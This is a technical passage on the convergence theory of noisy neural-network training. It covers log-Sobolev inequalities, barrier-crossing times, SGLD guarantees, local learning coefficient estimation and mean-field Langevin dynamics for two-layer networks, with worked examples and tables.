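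Both tests use models that are linear in their weights. The inequality also covers nonlinear networks, but the distribution of their weights is generally not Gaussian, which makes $J_k$ much harder to calculate. The inequality contains the inverse of $C$, which does not exist when a network has more weights than training examples. If the average gradient depends on $z$ in a direction without batch noise, the drift budget is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

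## How fast should noisy training approach the Gibbs distribution?

Optimal transport gives the least time in which the distribution of the weights can change. For training one would also like a bound in the other direction, on how long the flow can take to come close to the Gibbs distribution $\pi$. Such a bound follows from the dissipation identity, which in terms of relative entropy reads

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=-T\,I(\rho\,\|\,\pi).$$

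Here $I$ is the relative Fisher information, the mean of $\|\nabla\log(\rho/\pi)\|^2$ under $\rho$. The flow would stall if $I$ could be tiny while $D$ was still large. The log-Sobolev inequality rules this out. A distribution $\pi$ satisfies it with constant $\alpha>0$ if every $\rho$ obeys

$$D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\le\frac1{2\alpha}\,I(\rho\,\|\,\pi).$$

Then $dD/dt\le-2\alpha T D$, and therefore

$$D(\rho_t\,\|\,\pi)\le e^{-2\alpha Tt}\,D(\rho_0\,\|\,\pi).$$

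For a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian with variance $T/\lambda$, and $\alpha=\lambda/T$. The temperature cancels, so the rate is $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The Gaussian cloud that starts with mean 2 and variance 1 at $\lambda=T=1$ attains this rate exactly, since its relative entropy is $2e^{-2t}$.

### Convexity along transport paths

Dominique Bakry and Michel Émery extended the Gaussian result to every loss whose curvature is at least $\lambda$ in all directions. The log-Sobolev constant is again at least $\lambda/T$, so the relative entropy falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Otto's geometry gives a short explanation.

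Robert McCann introduced the notion of displacement convexity. A function of distributions is displacement convex if it is convex along every geodesic in Wasserstein space, where each bit of mass travels in a straight line at constant speed. When $L$ is convex, both parts of the free energy, the mean loss and the negative entropy, are displacement convex. If $L$ has curvature at least $\lambda$, the second derivative of the mean loss along a geodesic is at least $\lambda W_2^2$, where $W_2$ is the distance between the endpoints. As an example for the entropy, the standard deviation $s$ changes linearly along the geodesic between two Gaussians on a line, and the negative entropy is $-\log s$ plus a constant, which is convex in $s$.

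Let $G$ be the steepness of $F$ at $\rho$ and $W$ the distance from $\rho$ to $\pi$. Because $F$ curves upwards, it falls by at most $GW-\lambda W^2/2$ between $\rho$ and $\pi$, which is at most $G^2/(2\lambda)$ for any $W$. The fall equals $T\,D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ and $G^2$ equals $T^2I(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, so this bound is the log-Sobolev inequality with $\alpha=\lambda/T$.

For any loss, even a nonconvex one, the free energy is convex in $s$ along the blend $(1-s)\rho_0+s\rho_1$ of two distributions. This convexity gives no convergence rate, because training runs move continuously and cannot follow such a blend.

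Otto and Cédric Villani showed that the log-Sobolev inequality also bounds the Wasserstein distance, with $W_2(\rho,\pi)^2\le 2D(\rho\,\|\,\pi)/\alpha$, so the distance to $\pi$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha Tt}$, up to a constant factor. Vempala and Wibisono (2019) review these results in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* and stress that the inequality holds well beyond convex losses. If we add a term to the loss that varies by at most $b$, the inequality still holds, and $\alpha$ shrinks by at most a factor of $e^{b/T}$.

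Having more weights need not slow the flow either. If the weights are independent under $\pi$, their joint constant is the smallest of their individual constants. For example, if a million such weights each start with a relative entropy of 2, the total falls from 2 million to 0.01 within $9.6/\lambda$ units of time, where $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature.

### Two valleys

The loss $L=0.1\,(\theta^2-1)^2$ has valleys at $-1$ and $1$, with a barrier of height 0.1 between them. If all runs start in the left valley at $T=0.01$, their distribution within that valley matches the shape of the Gibbs distribution there after a few units of time, but the right valley is still empty. The ratio $\rho/\pi$ is then about 2 on the left and 0 on the right, and the relative entropy is $\log2$. The ratio changes only near the top of the barrier, where there are hardly any runs, so the relative Fisher information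 is tiny. The constant $\alpha$ must therefore be tiny too.

The average time before a run crosses the barrier is proportional to $e^{\text{barrier}/T}$, according to the Arrhenius law from chemistry. Hendrik Kramers worked out the factor in front. In one dimension it is $2\pi/\sqrt{\lambda_v\lambda_s}$, where $\lambda_v$ is the curvature at the bottom of the valley and $\lambda_s$ is the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier. Here $\lambda_v = 0.8$ and $\lambda_s = 0.4$, so the factor is 11.1.

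| Temperature | $e^{\text{barrier}/T}$ | Average crossing time | Steps at $\eta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 148 | 1,650 | 16,500 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 245,000 | 2.4 million |
| 0.005 | 485 million | 5.4 billion | 54 billion |

Menz and Schlichting (2014), in *Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape*, proved formulas of this type in any number of dimensions. They treat both the log-Sobolev inequality and the weaker Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any function under $\pi$ by a constant times its mean squared gradient. Both inequalities give rates that shrink exponentially as $T$ falls, and the barrier in the exponent is the climb out of a shallower valley towards the deepest one. When the valleys differ in depth, the log-Sobolev bound is worse than the Poincaré bound by a factor of roughly the difference in depth divided by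 $T$. Inside a single valley, their Poincaré bound gives a settling time that does not grow as $T$ falls.

The long wait may not matter if the aim is a low loss. In the example, the runs in the left valley already have the same mean loss as the full Gibbs distribution, and their free energy is only $T\log2$, or about 0.007, above its minimum. The wait matters if the empty valley is deeper, or if the aim is a Bayesian posterior with the right share of probability in each valley. These times assume isotropic noise, and SGD's own noise gives different times.

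Menz and Schlichting assume that the minima are isolated points. *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures* (Gong, He and Shen, 2025) instead studies minima that form one connected surface. For example, with two weights, the loss $r^3/3-r^2/2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, has its minima on the circle $r=1$. Runs drop onto the circle and then diffuse around it without having to climb. The slowest-decaying deviation from the Gibbs distribution shrinks as $e^{-Tt}$, or by a factor of $e$ every 100 units of time at $T=0.01$. The paper proves that, for a class of such losses at low enough temperature, the time to equilibrium grows only like $1/T$, up to logarithms. In this class, every critical point away from the minima must be a local maximum, which rules out saddle points. This restriction is hard to reconcile with neural networks, where saddle points appear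 even with two weights.

### What finite steps guarantee

Vempala and Wibisono carried the exponential rate over to the Langevin algorithm. They assume that $\pi$ satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\alpha$ and that the curvature of the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$ in every direction. For $d$ weights and a step size $\eta\le\alpha T/(4M^2)$, their theorem in the present notation is

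$$D(\rho_k\,\|\,\pi)\le e^{-\alpha T\eta k}\,D(\rho_0\,\|\,\pi)+\frac{8\eta\,d\,M^2}{\alpha T}.$$

The exponent in the convergence bound is half that of the continuous flow, and the last term accounts for the algorithm's permanent bias. The bound does not depend on convexity or on third derivatives of the loss.

The theorem's constants are far from tight. For one weight with $\lambda=T=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, it bounds the final relative entropy by 0.8, while the exact value is 0.00067. The gap is larger with two valleys, because the number of steps the theorem requires grows as $1/\alpha^2$. One example is the loss with the barrier of 0.1 at $T=0.01$, with its outer walls replaced by parabolas so that the curvature stays below 0.8. To guarantee a relative entropy of 0.1 from a start in one valley, the theorem requires a step size of about $8\times10^{-8}$ and about four trillion steps. At $\eta=0.1$,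 an average run crosses the barrier within 2.4 million steps.

In Wasserstein distance, the step size also has to shrink as $1/\sqrt d$. *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models* (2026) notes that this is typically unavoidable, even for a Gaussian, and that such guarantees don't explain how well the algorithm often works in practice. One reason for this gap is that $W_2$ adds up the errors of all the weights. With a million weights of variance 1, a total distance of 1 is only a thousandth of a run's typical distance from the centre of the distribution.

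### Mini-batch gradients and non-convex losses

SGLD, the Langevin algorithm with mini-batch gradients, has a theorem for losses with many valleys. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, assume that each example's gradient changes at a rate of at most $M$, and that each example's loss is dissipative:

$$\theta\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\ge m\|\theta\|^2-b\qquad\text{for some } m>0,\; b\ge0 .$$

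Far from the origin, the slope therefore always pushes the weights inwards, but the landscape near the origin can be arbitrarily complicated. The weights must also start from a distribution with thin tails, such as a narrow Gaussian.

The proof has two stages. SGLD stays close to the Langevin equation for a while, with an error that grows in proportion to $t$, and the Langevin equation approaches $\pi$ exponentially. One first picks $t$ large enough and then $\eta$ small enough. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the theorem bounds the expected loss on new data, above the best possible, by a sum of terms of the order

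$$\frac{(1/T+d)^2}{T\lambda_*}\Big(B^{-1/4}\log\frac1\varepsilon+\varepsilon\Big),\qquad \frac{(1/T+d)^2}{\lambda_*N},\qquad d\,T\log\Big(1+\frac1T\Big),$$

after a number of steps of order $(d+1/T)/(T\lambda_*\varepsilon^4)$, up to logarithms. The spectral gap $\lambda_*$ comes from the Poincaré inequality, and a small gap means slow convergence.

The assumptions allow the gap $\lambda_*$ to be tiny. The general estimate of Raginsky and colleagues, which they call very conservative, allows $1/\lambda_*$ to grow exponentially in $d+1/T$. Under this estimate, the excess loss falls only as $1/\log N$, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of weights. They note that the exponential dependence on $1/T$ is unavoidable when there are several minima, but the dependence on $d$ can disappear for losses with suitable structure. The step size $\eta$ is also impractically small.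 Even for $\varepsilon=0.1$, it must be below $3.6\times10^{-6}$, and their suggested batch size is at least $1/\eta$, or about 280,000 examples.

Runs also need a low temperature to end with a low loss. In a quadratic valley with $d$ curved directions, the mean loss under the Gibbs distribution is $dT/2$ above the minimum. If $d$ is a million, an excess of 0.1 requires $T=2\times10^{-7}$, and the time to cross a barrier of height 0.1 then contains the factor $e^{500{,}000}$. At a temperature high enough for runs to cross barriers in reasonable time, the same network would have a very high loss.

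In *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization*, Naldi, Rando and colleagues (2026) reduced how strongly the number of steps depends on the log-Sobolev constant $\alpha$. For exact gradients, they calculate that the 2017 argument requires a number of steps proportional to $\alpha^{-5}$, and they reduce this to $\alpha^{-2}$. The older proof converts relative entropy into Wasserstein distance and then into a difference in loss, which introduces extra factors of $1/\alpha$. Naldi and colleagues go from relative entropy to the loss directly. If $1/\alpha$ contains the factor $e^{10}$, as in the example with two valleys, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Their framework also allows mini-batch gradients, including biased ones, provided the mean squared error grows no faster than $\|\theta\|^2$. The $\alpha^{-2}$ factor still grows exponentially with the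 height of the barrier.

In the 2017 bound, mini-batch noise contributes a term with $B^{-1/4}$ that does not shrink with the step size. This is a weakness of the proof, because the added noise is much larger than the batch noise when steps are small. Progress here has come for better-behaved losses. Li and Wang (2022) showed in *A sharp uniform-in-time error estimate for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that SGLD stays within a relative entropy of order $\eta^2$ of the Langevin equation at all times. They assume, among other things, that gradient errors are bounded and that training starts near the target.

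Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, weakened the conditions on the noise in October 2026. They require curvature between $\lambda>0$ and $M$ everywhere, and a gradient error $e=g-\nabla L$ that has mean zero and does not change too abruptly with the weights. Let $s_2^2$ be the mean of $\|e\|^2$ under $\pi$ and $s_4^4$ the mean of $\|e\|^4$. Once $\eta$ is small enough, the final distribution $\rho_\infty$ satisfies

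$$W_2(\rho_\infty,\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac T\lambda}\left[12\,\eta M\sqrt d+\min\Big(\frac{\eta\,s_4^2}{2T},\;s_2\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{T}}\Big)\right].$$

The usual proof, which compares two runs that receive the same added noise, gives only the expression with $\sqrt\eta$. A single weight shows where the better one comes from. One step adds Gaussian noise of variance $2\eta T$, and the batch error raises this to $2\eta T+\eta^2s_2^2$. The batch error itself is of order $\eta$, but combined with the added noise it increases the standard deviation by only about $\eta^2s_2^2/(2\sqrt{2\eta T})$, which is of order $\eta^{3/2}$. Halving the step size then halves the bias, instead of reducing it by 29 percent.

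Blurring works less well for rare, enormous errors. Paulin and Whalley construct a gradient error that is zero except about once in a hundred million steps, when it is $\pm20{,}000$. Its standard deviation is only 2, but the bias scales as $\sqrt\eta$ until the step size $\eta$ is very small. So bounding the variance of the gradients is not enough to guarantee the faster rate.

### Do neural networks meet the assumptions?

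A network with two weights $a$ and $b$ and loss $L=\frac12(ab-1)^2$ has no Gibbs distribution. For fixed $a$, the integral of $e^{-L/T}$ over $b$ is $\sqrt{2\pi T}/|a|$, and the integral of this over $a$ diverges because the solutions $ab=1$ extend to infinity without any increase in loss. The same happens in every network with an unused weight, or with rectified linear units whose incoming weights can be multiplied by a positive factor and outgoing weights divided by it without changing the loss.

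Weight decay, which adds $\frac\gamma2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, fixes this. It also supplies the quadratic growth at infinity that Menz and Schlichting give as a necessary condition for a log-Sobolev inequality. In the example, it makes the loss dissipative, since $2ab(ab-1)$ is never below $-\frac12$. But where weight decay is the only force, the relative entropy is only guaranteed to decay as $e^{-2\gamma t}$. At that rate, with $\gamma=10^{-4}$, it takes 5,000 units of time, or 50,000 steps at $\eta=0.1$, to fall by a factor of $e$.

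Weight decay also turns the two curves of solutions into two isolated minima, at $a=b=\pm\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, with a saddle point at the origin. For $\gamma=0.01$ the barrier is 0.49, which at $T=0.01$ gives an Arrhenius factor of about $2\times10^{21}$. The two minima have the same product $ab$, so they compute the same function. Larger networks have many such copies, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. Unless low-loss paths connect the copies, convergence over the whole of weight space takes an extremely long time, most of it spent spreading probability among copies that compute the same function.

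The bound on curvature is harder to satisfy. In a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, the loss is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) proves this for a regression task. With two or more layers, the gradient grows faster than linearly, and the paper cites a theorem of Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden that the Langevin algorithm diverges in this case. In the two-weight network, for example, plain gradient steps from $a=b=5$ with $\eta=0.1$ take both weights to $-7$, then to 26.6, then to about $-1{,}850$. Weight decay does not help, because it adds to the curvature.

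Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025) show in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size* that enough weight decay guarantees a Poincaré inequality for networks with one hidden layer, smooth activation functions, trained incoming weights and fixed outgoing weights. The full-gradient Langevin algorithm then converges to the Gibbs distribution. The required weight decay depends on the size of the data and of the outgoing weights, but not on the number of hidden units. However, the convergence rate depends on the Poincaré constant, and proving that this constant exists does not show that convergence is fast enough to be useful.

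### Sampling near a trained solution

Since global convergence is out of reach, Hitchcock and Hoogland propose a local test: do runs that start at a solution spread out around it as the Gibbs distribution would? They compare a single number, the local learning coefficient $q$. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\varepsilon^q$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, apart from logarithms. A valley that is quadratic in all $d$ directions has $q=d/2$, and flat directions make $q$ smaller. At low temperature the mean loss of the local Gibbs distribution lies about $qT$ above the minimum, so one can estimate $q$ from samples:

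$$\hat q=\frac{\text{mean loss of the samples}-L(\theta_0)}{T}.$$

The true $q$ is unknown for most networks, but recent exact formulas give it for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated solutions with known coefficients in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights, choosing those with the smallest $q$. They also used more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, where the calculation is still feasible. A quadratic penalty on the distance from the starting point kept the runs close to it.

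SGLD and four variants each had an average error near zero at some step size, but at those step sizes a significant fraction of the SGLD runs diverged. Two variants that rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions by $q$ more reliably. The errors also depended on the geometry of the solution. SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but gave values that were too low at those with the smallest $q$, while the two rescaled variants gave values that were too high at typical solutions.

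These results are encouraging for local sampling, but the test is narrow. Many distributions have the same mean loss as the Gibbs distribution, and runs that start at a solution and are kept near it never have to find it or cross a barrier. The success also lacks a theoretical explanation. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) still lists the lack of a convergence guarantee as a drawback of SGLD estimates, and develops an exact method for models with two weights.

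Choosing a step size becomes a practical problem when the true coefficient is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the coefficient for attention heads in a small four-layer language model. The RMSProp variant gave consistent values throughout training and failed visibly when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without obvious warning.

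## What changes when the distribution is over the neurons of one network?

When the distribution is over the neurons of a single two-layer network, each point is one neuron with perhaps a few hundred parameters, rather than a complete network. The flow therefore no longer has to spread over millions of dimensions or among valleys that differ only in the order of the hidden neurons.

Let $w$ list the parameters of one hidden neuron: its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight. On input $x$ the neuron contributes $h(w,x)$, for example $a\tanh(b\cdot x+c)$ with $w=(a,b,c)$, and a network of $m$ neurons computes the average

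$$f_\mu(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m h(w_i,x)=\int h(w,x)\,d\mu(w).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the neurons, which puts mass $1/m$ on each $w_i$. Swapping two neurons does not change $\mu$. In an infinitely wide network, $\mu$ can be a smooth density.

The loss is then a function of $\mu$, $R(\mu)=\mathbb E\,\ell(f_\mu(x),y)$, where $\ell$ compares the output with the label $y$. The output is linear in $\mu$, and squared error and the logistic loss are convex in the output, so with either one $R$ is convex in $\mu$. The loss is usually not convex in the weights. For example, suppose a network has no inputs, each neuron has one parameter $w$ and outputs $w^2$, and the loss is $\frac12(q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the average of $w^2$ over the neurons. The loss is zero when every neuron has $w=1$, and also when every neuron has $w=-1$. Averaging these two sets of weights gives every neuron $w=0$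 and a loss of $\frac12$, while averaging the two distributions puts half the neurons at each value and keeps the loss at zero.

### The flow of the neurons

The first variation of $R$ is

$$V[\mu](w)=\mathbb E\big[\ell'(f_\mu(x),y)\,h(w,x)\big],$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative with respect to the output. Shifting neuron $i$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes $R$ by $\frac1m\nabla V[\mu](w_i)\cdot\delta$. Each neuron's gradient thus carries a factor $1/m$, and the theory multiplies the step size by $m$ to compensate. In continuous time, gradient descent becomes

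$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-\nabla V[\mu_t](w_i),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{\partial\mu}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(\mu\,\nabla V[\mu]\big).$$

By Otto's formula, this is the Wasserstein gradient flow of $R$. The distribution over training runs follows the same kind of equation at $T=0$, but with the fixed loss $L$ in place of $V[\mu]$, because runs do not affect one another. Neurons do affect one another, because each neuron's gradient depends on the error of the whole network.

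*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) and *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) derived this flow as the limit of wide networks. Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden did so in the same year, as did Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos. Physicists call it a mean-field limit, because each particle is affected only by the average of all the others.

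For squared error, Mei and colleagues write the loss as an energy of interacting particles. Up to constants, it contains a term $-\mathbb E[y\,h(w,x)]$ for each neuron, which favours outputs that correlate with the labels, and a term $\mathbb E[h(w,x)\,h(w',x)]$ for each pair, which pushes neurons with similar outputs apart. They proved that SGD on fresh examples stays close to the flow. For neurons with $d$ parameters, the error up to time $t$ is at most of order

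$$e^{Kt}\sqrt{d\,\max(1/m,\eta)},$$

apart from logarithms, with a constant $K$ that depends on the problem. In a simulation with 800 neurons and 40 inputs, the histogram of the neurons' weights closely matched the numerical solution of the equation.

In the mean-field limit the neurons travel a finite distance, but under a different scaling very wide networks enter the neural tangent kernel regime, in which each weight barely moves and the hidden neurons learn no new features.

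### When does the flow reach the best network?

Even though the loss is convex in $\mu$, the flow can stop at a distribution that is not a minimum, because each neuron has to move continuously. In the example, a neuron must pass through $0$ to get from $1$ to $-1$. Mei and colleagues constructed a case with a non-monotone activation function in which SGD ended at a low or a high loss depending on the initialisation, and the limiting equation predicted both outcomes.

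Chizat and Bach found a condition on the initialisation that rules out such failures. One version of their theorem covers neurons whose output quadruples when $w$ doubles, such as $h(w,x)=(w\cdot x)^2$. The support of $\mu_0$ must lie within some large sphere, and every continuous path from that sphere to some smaller one must meet the support. If the loss is also convex and smooth, and the flow converges in $W_2$, its limit is a global minimiser.

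An example with two inputs shows what separation does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, let the target be $x_2^2$, and start all neurons on the horizontal axis, $w=(a,0)$. By symmetry they never leave it, and their lowest possible mean squared error is $8/3$, reached when the output is $x_1^2/3$. At that point $V[\mu]$ equals $-\frac83b^2$ at a neuron $(0,b)$, so any neuron on the vertical axis would move outwards and begin to fit the target, but there are none there. A ring of neurons around the origin separates the spheres and has neurons in every direction. The proof shows that the flow preserves separation, so some neurons can always escape in a direction where $V[\mu]$ is negative.

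For sigmoid neurons, a suitable initialisation sets all outgoing weights to zero and spreads the incoming weights over the whole space. Rectified linear units need a modified parameterisation because the usual one has discontinuous gradients. The theorem assumes that the flow converges and gives no rate of convergence. With more than one parameter per neuron, finitely many neurons can't separate the spheres, so strictly the theorem describes only the limit of infinitely many neurons. In a small experiment with rectified linear units and a target made of four neurons, Chizat and Bach found that training failed with five neurons but succeeded with ten and a hundred.

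### Mini-batch noise moves the neurons together

Mini-batch noise does not add the diffusion term $T\Delta\mu$ to the equation for the distribution over neurons, as isotropic noise does for the distribution over runs. Different runs draw different batches, but all neurons in a network learn from the same batch. Two neurons with identical weights therefore receive identical gradients at every step, so batch noise cannot separate them. The noise can move, stretch or squeeze a cloud of neurons, but it cannot spread a single point into a smooth density as diffusion would.

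Batch noise also vanishes as the steps shrink, so plain SGD has no diffusion term in the limit that Mei and colleagues study. They obtain a diffusion term only for a variant that adds independent Gaussian noise to every neuron at every step.

To see what the shared noise does produce, one has to keep $\eta$ positive while the width grows. Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi (2022), in *Conservative SPDEs as fluctuating mean field limits of stochastic gradient descent*, started from a stochastic differential equation that approximates SGD and proved that its wide limit is

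$$d\mu=\nabla\cdot(\mu\nabla V[\mu])\,dt+\frac{\eta}{2B}\sum_{a,b}\frac{\partial^2(A_{ab}\,\mu)}{\partial w_a\partial w_b}\,dt-\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\nabla\cdot\Big(\mu\int G(w,\mu,x)\,W(dx,dt)\Big).$$

$G$ is the gradient at neuron $w$ from example $x$ minus the average over examples, and $A$ is the covariance matrix of $G$. The noise $W$ varies over examples and time but is the same for every neuron.

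The middle term looks just like diffusion, and it is easy to misread. Suppose that every neuron on a line receives the same random push, so that at time $t$ they have all moved by $\sqrt s\,W_t$. Their density slides back and forth without changing shape. Stochastic calculus nevertheless gives

$$d\mu=\frac s2\,\frac{\partial^2\mu}{\partial w^2}\,dt-\sqrt s\,\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial w}\,dW,$$

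which has a second derivative too. Its spreading effect and the random term combine into a pure shift. Averaging over many runs removes the random term and leaves the heat equation. So the same noise can diffuse the average over runs without diffusing the neurons of any one network.

Gess and colleagues also bounded the distance between a finite network and these limits. Over a fixed time, the mean squared Wasserstein distance between the distribution of $m$ neurons and the solution of the stochastic equation is at most a constant times its initial value, and the constant does not depend on $\eta$. The mean squared distance between that solution and the noiseless flow is at most of order $\eta$. If the width grows at least in proportion to $1/\eta$, the network's random departures from the noiseless flow have size $\sqrt\eta$, and the stochastic equation reproduces their distribution.

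An initial squared distance of order $1/m$ is too optimistic when neurons have many parameters. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (Arnese and Lacker, 2026) uses a classical lower bound which implies that $m$ points cannot approximate a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions to a squared distance below order $m^{-2/d}$. With $d=10$, a thousand times as many neurons might reduce the squared distance only fourfold. However, the squared sampling error of the network's initial output does fall as $1/m$, because the output is an average over neurons.

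### Adding the noise by hand

With independent noise for every neuron, the algorithm is

$$w_i^{k+1}=w_i^k-\eta\,\nabla V[\mu_k](w_i^k)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi_i^k .$$

From here on $V$ includes weight decay, so it is the first variation of $G(\mu)=R(\mu)+\frac\gamma2\int\|w\|^2d\mu$. As $m$ grows and $\eta$ shrinks, $\mu$ follows the mean-field Langevin dynamics,

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(\mu\nabla V[\mu])+T\Delta\mu .$$

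This is the Wasserstein gradient flow of the free energy $F(\mu)=G(\mu)-T\,H(\mu)$, where $H(\mu)$ now measures how varied the neurons of one network are.

Both uses of Wasserstein space apply to this algorithm. The whole network follows an ordinary Langevin equation in $md$ dimensions, except that time runs $m$ times as fast. In the units of the flow over runs, its temperature is $T/m$. A network of a thousand neurons, each at $T=0.1$, therefore has a temperature of $0.0001$ as a whole.

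At the minimum of $F$, the function $V[\mu]+T\log\mu$ must be constant, so the best distribution $\mu_*$ satisfies

$$\mu_*\propto e^{-V[\mu_*]/T}.$$

It looks like a Gibbs distribution, but $\mu_*$ appears on both sides. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, therefore attach to every $\mu$ a proximal Gibbs distribution, $\pi_\mu\propto e^{-V[\mu]/T}$. It is the distribution the neurons would settle into if the network's errors stayed frozen at their present values. The flow then becomes

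$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial t}=T\,\nabla\cdot\Big(\mu\,\nabla\log\frac{\mu}{\pi_\mu}\Big),$$

so the neurons chase a target that moves as they do. They have reached the minimum when $\mu=\pi_\mu$.

### Why the convergence is exponential

Nitanda and colleagues and, independently, Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved exponential convergence with the same argument. The dissipation identity gives

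$$\frac{dF}{dt}=-T^2\,I(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\mu).$$

Assume that every $\pi_\mu$ satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant $\alpha$. Then $I(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\mu)\ge2\alpha D(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\mu)$. This inequality bounds the relative entropy to $\pi_\mu$, which changes with $\mu$, but the aim is to bound how far $F$ is from its minimum.

Convexity closes the gap. Since $G$ lies above its tangent at $\mu$, we have $G(\mu)-G(\mu_*)\le\int V[\mu]\,d(\mu-\mu_*)$. Subtracting the entropy terms and using $V[\mu]=-T\log\pi_\mu$ plus a constant gives

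$$F(\mu)-F(\mu_*)\le T\,D(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\mu)-T\,D(\mu_*\,\|\,\pi_\mu)\le T\,D(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\mu).$$

The tangent at $\mu_*$ gives a lower bound in the same way. Chizat calls the pair the entropy sandwich:

$$T\,D(\mu\,\|\,\mu_*)\le F(\mu)-F(\mu_*)\le T\,D(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\mu).$$

Hence $dF/dt\le-2\alpha T\,[F(\mu)-F(\mu_*)]$, so the excess free energy shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha Tt}$. For a fixed loss $L$, the sandwich inequality becomes an equality and we recover the earlier theorem.

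We can check this on the network with output $w^2$. If $\gamma=T=1$ and the neurons follow a centred Gaussian of variance $q$, then $\pi_\mu$ is a Gaussian of variance $1/(2q-1)$, and the minimum is at $q=1$.

| Variance of the neurons | Variance of $\pi_\mu$ | Lower bound | Excess free energy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.451 |
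| 2 | 0.333 | 0.153 | 0.653 | 1.604 |

When the neurons are too spread out, their proximal Gibbs distribution overshoots and is too narrow. For $q\le\frac12$ the proximal Gibbs distribution does not exist, because the network's output is so low that the error term outweighs weight decay and pushes neurons out to infinity. This example therefore fails the assumption that all $\pi_\mu$ share one constant. Chizat notes that the inequality has to hold only for distributions with no more free energy than the initial one. In this example, that weaker condition is met whenever the initial free energy is less than 0.22 above the minimum.

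If the output of a neuron never exceeds $K$ in size, the assumption always holds. With the logistic loss, the data then change $V$ by at most $2K$ from one neuron to another, and

$$\alpha\ge\frac\gamma T\,e^{-2K/T}.$$

The guaranteed time does not depend on the width of the network, but it depends strongly on the temperature. With $K=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the guaranteed time for the excess to fall by a factor of $e$ is 370 at $T=1$ and 24 billion at $T=0.1$. A high temperature, however, adds error, because the entropy term keeps the neurons from fitting the data. Mei and colleagues bound this error by a constant times $dT$. For that bound to guarantee a fixed accuracy, $T$ must shrink like $1/d$, and the guaranteed time then grows exponentially in the number of parameters per neuron, which is still far better than growing exponentially in the number of weights in the network.

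Lowering the temperature $T$ during training can in principle bring $G$ to its minimum despite the noise. Chizat proved this for $T$ proportional to $1/\log t$, with a large enough constant, but $G$ approaches the minimum only at the rate $\log\log t/\log t$. In an experiment that fitted 50 particles to 10 target points on a two-dimensional torus, lowering $T$ much faster, in proportion to $1/t$, consistently beat noiseless descent.

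Chizat acknowledges that the theory relies entirely on added noise, although wide networks often train well without any, and that the entropy term may hurt predictions. The bound on $K$ also excludes an ordinary neuron $a\,\phi(b\cdot x)$, because its outgoing weight $a$ can be arbitrarily large.

### Finite width, finite steps and mini-batches

A program has finitely many neurons, takes finite steps and uses mini-batch gradients. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, bounded all three errors at once. In their algorithm the neurons share each mini-batch but receive separate Gaussian noise. For exact gradients, the bound in the form given by Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, is

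$$\text{excess after }k\text{ steps}\;\le\;e^{-\alpha T\eta k/2}\,\Delta_0+\frac{K_1(T\eta+\eta^2)}{\alpha T}+\frac{K_2\,T}{\alpha\,m}.$$

The excess is the finite network's free energy per neuron minus the infinite-width minimum, and $\Delta_0$ is the initial excess. The middle term comes from finite steps and the last from finite width. Neither grows with time, unlike the factor $e^{Kt}$ in the 2018 bound.

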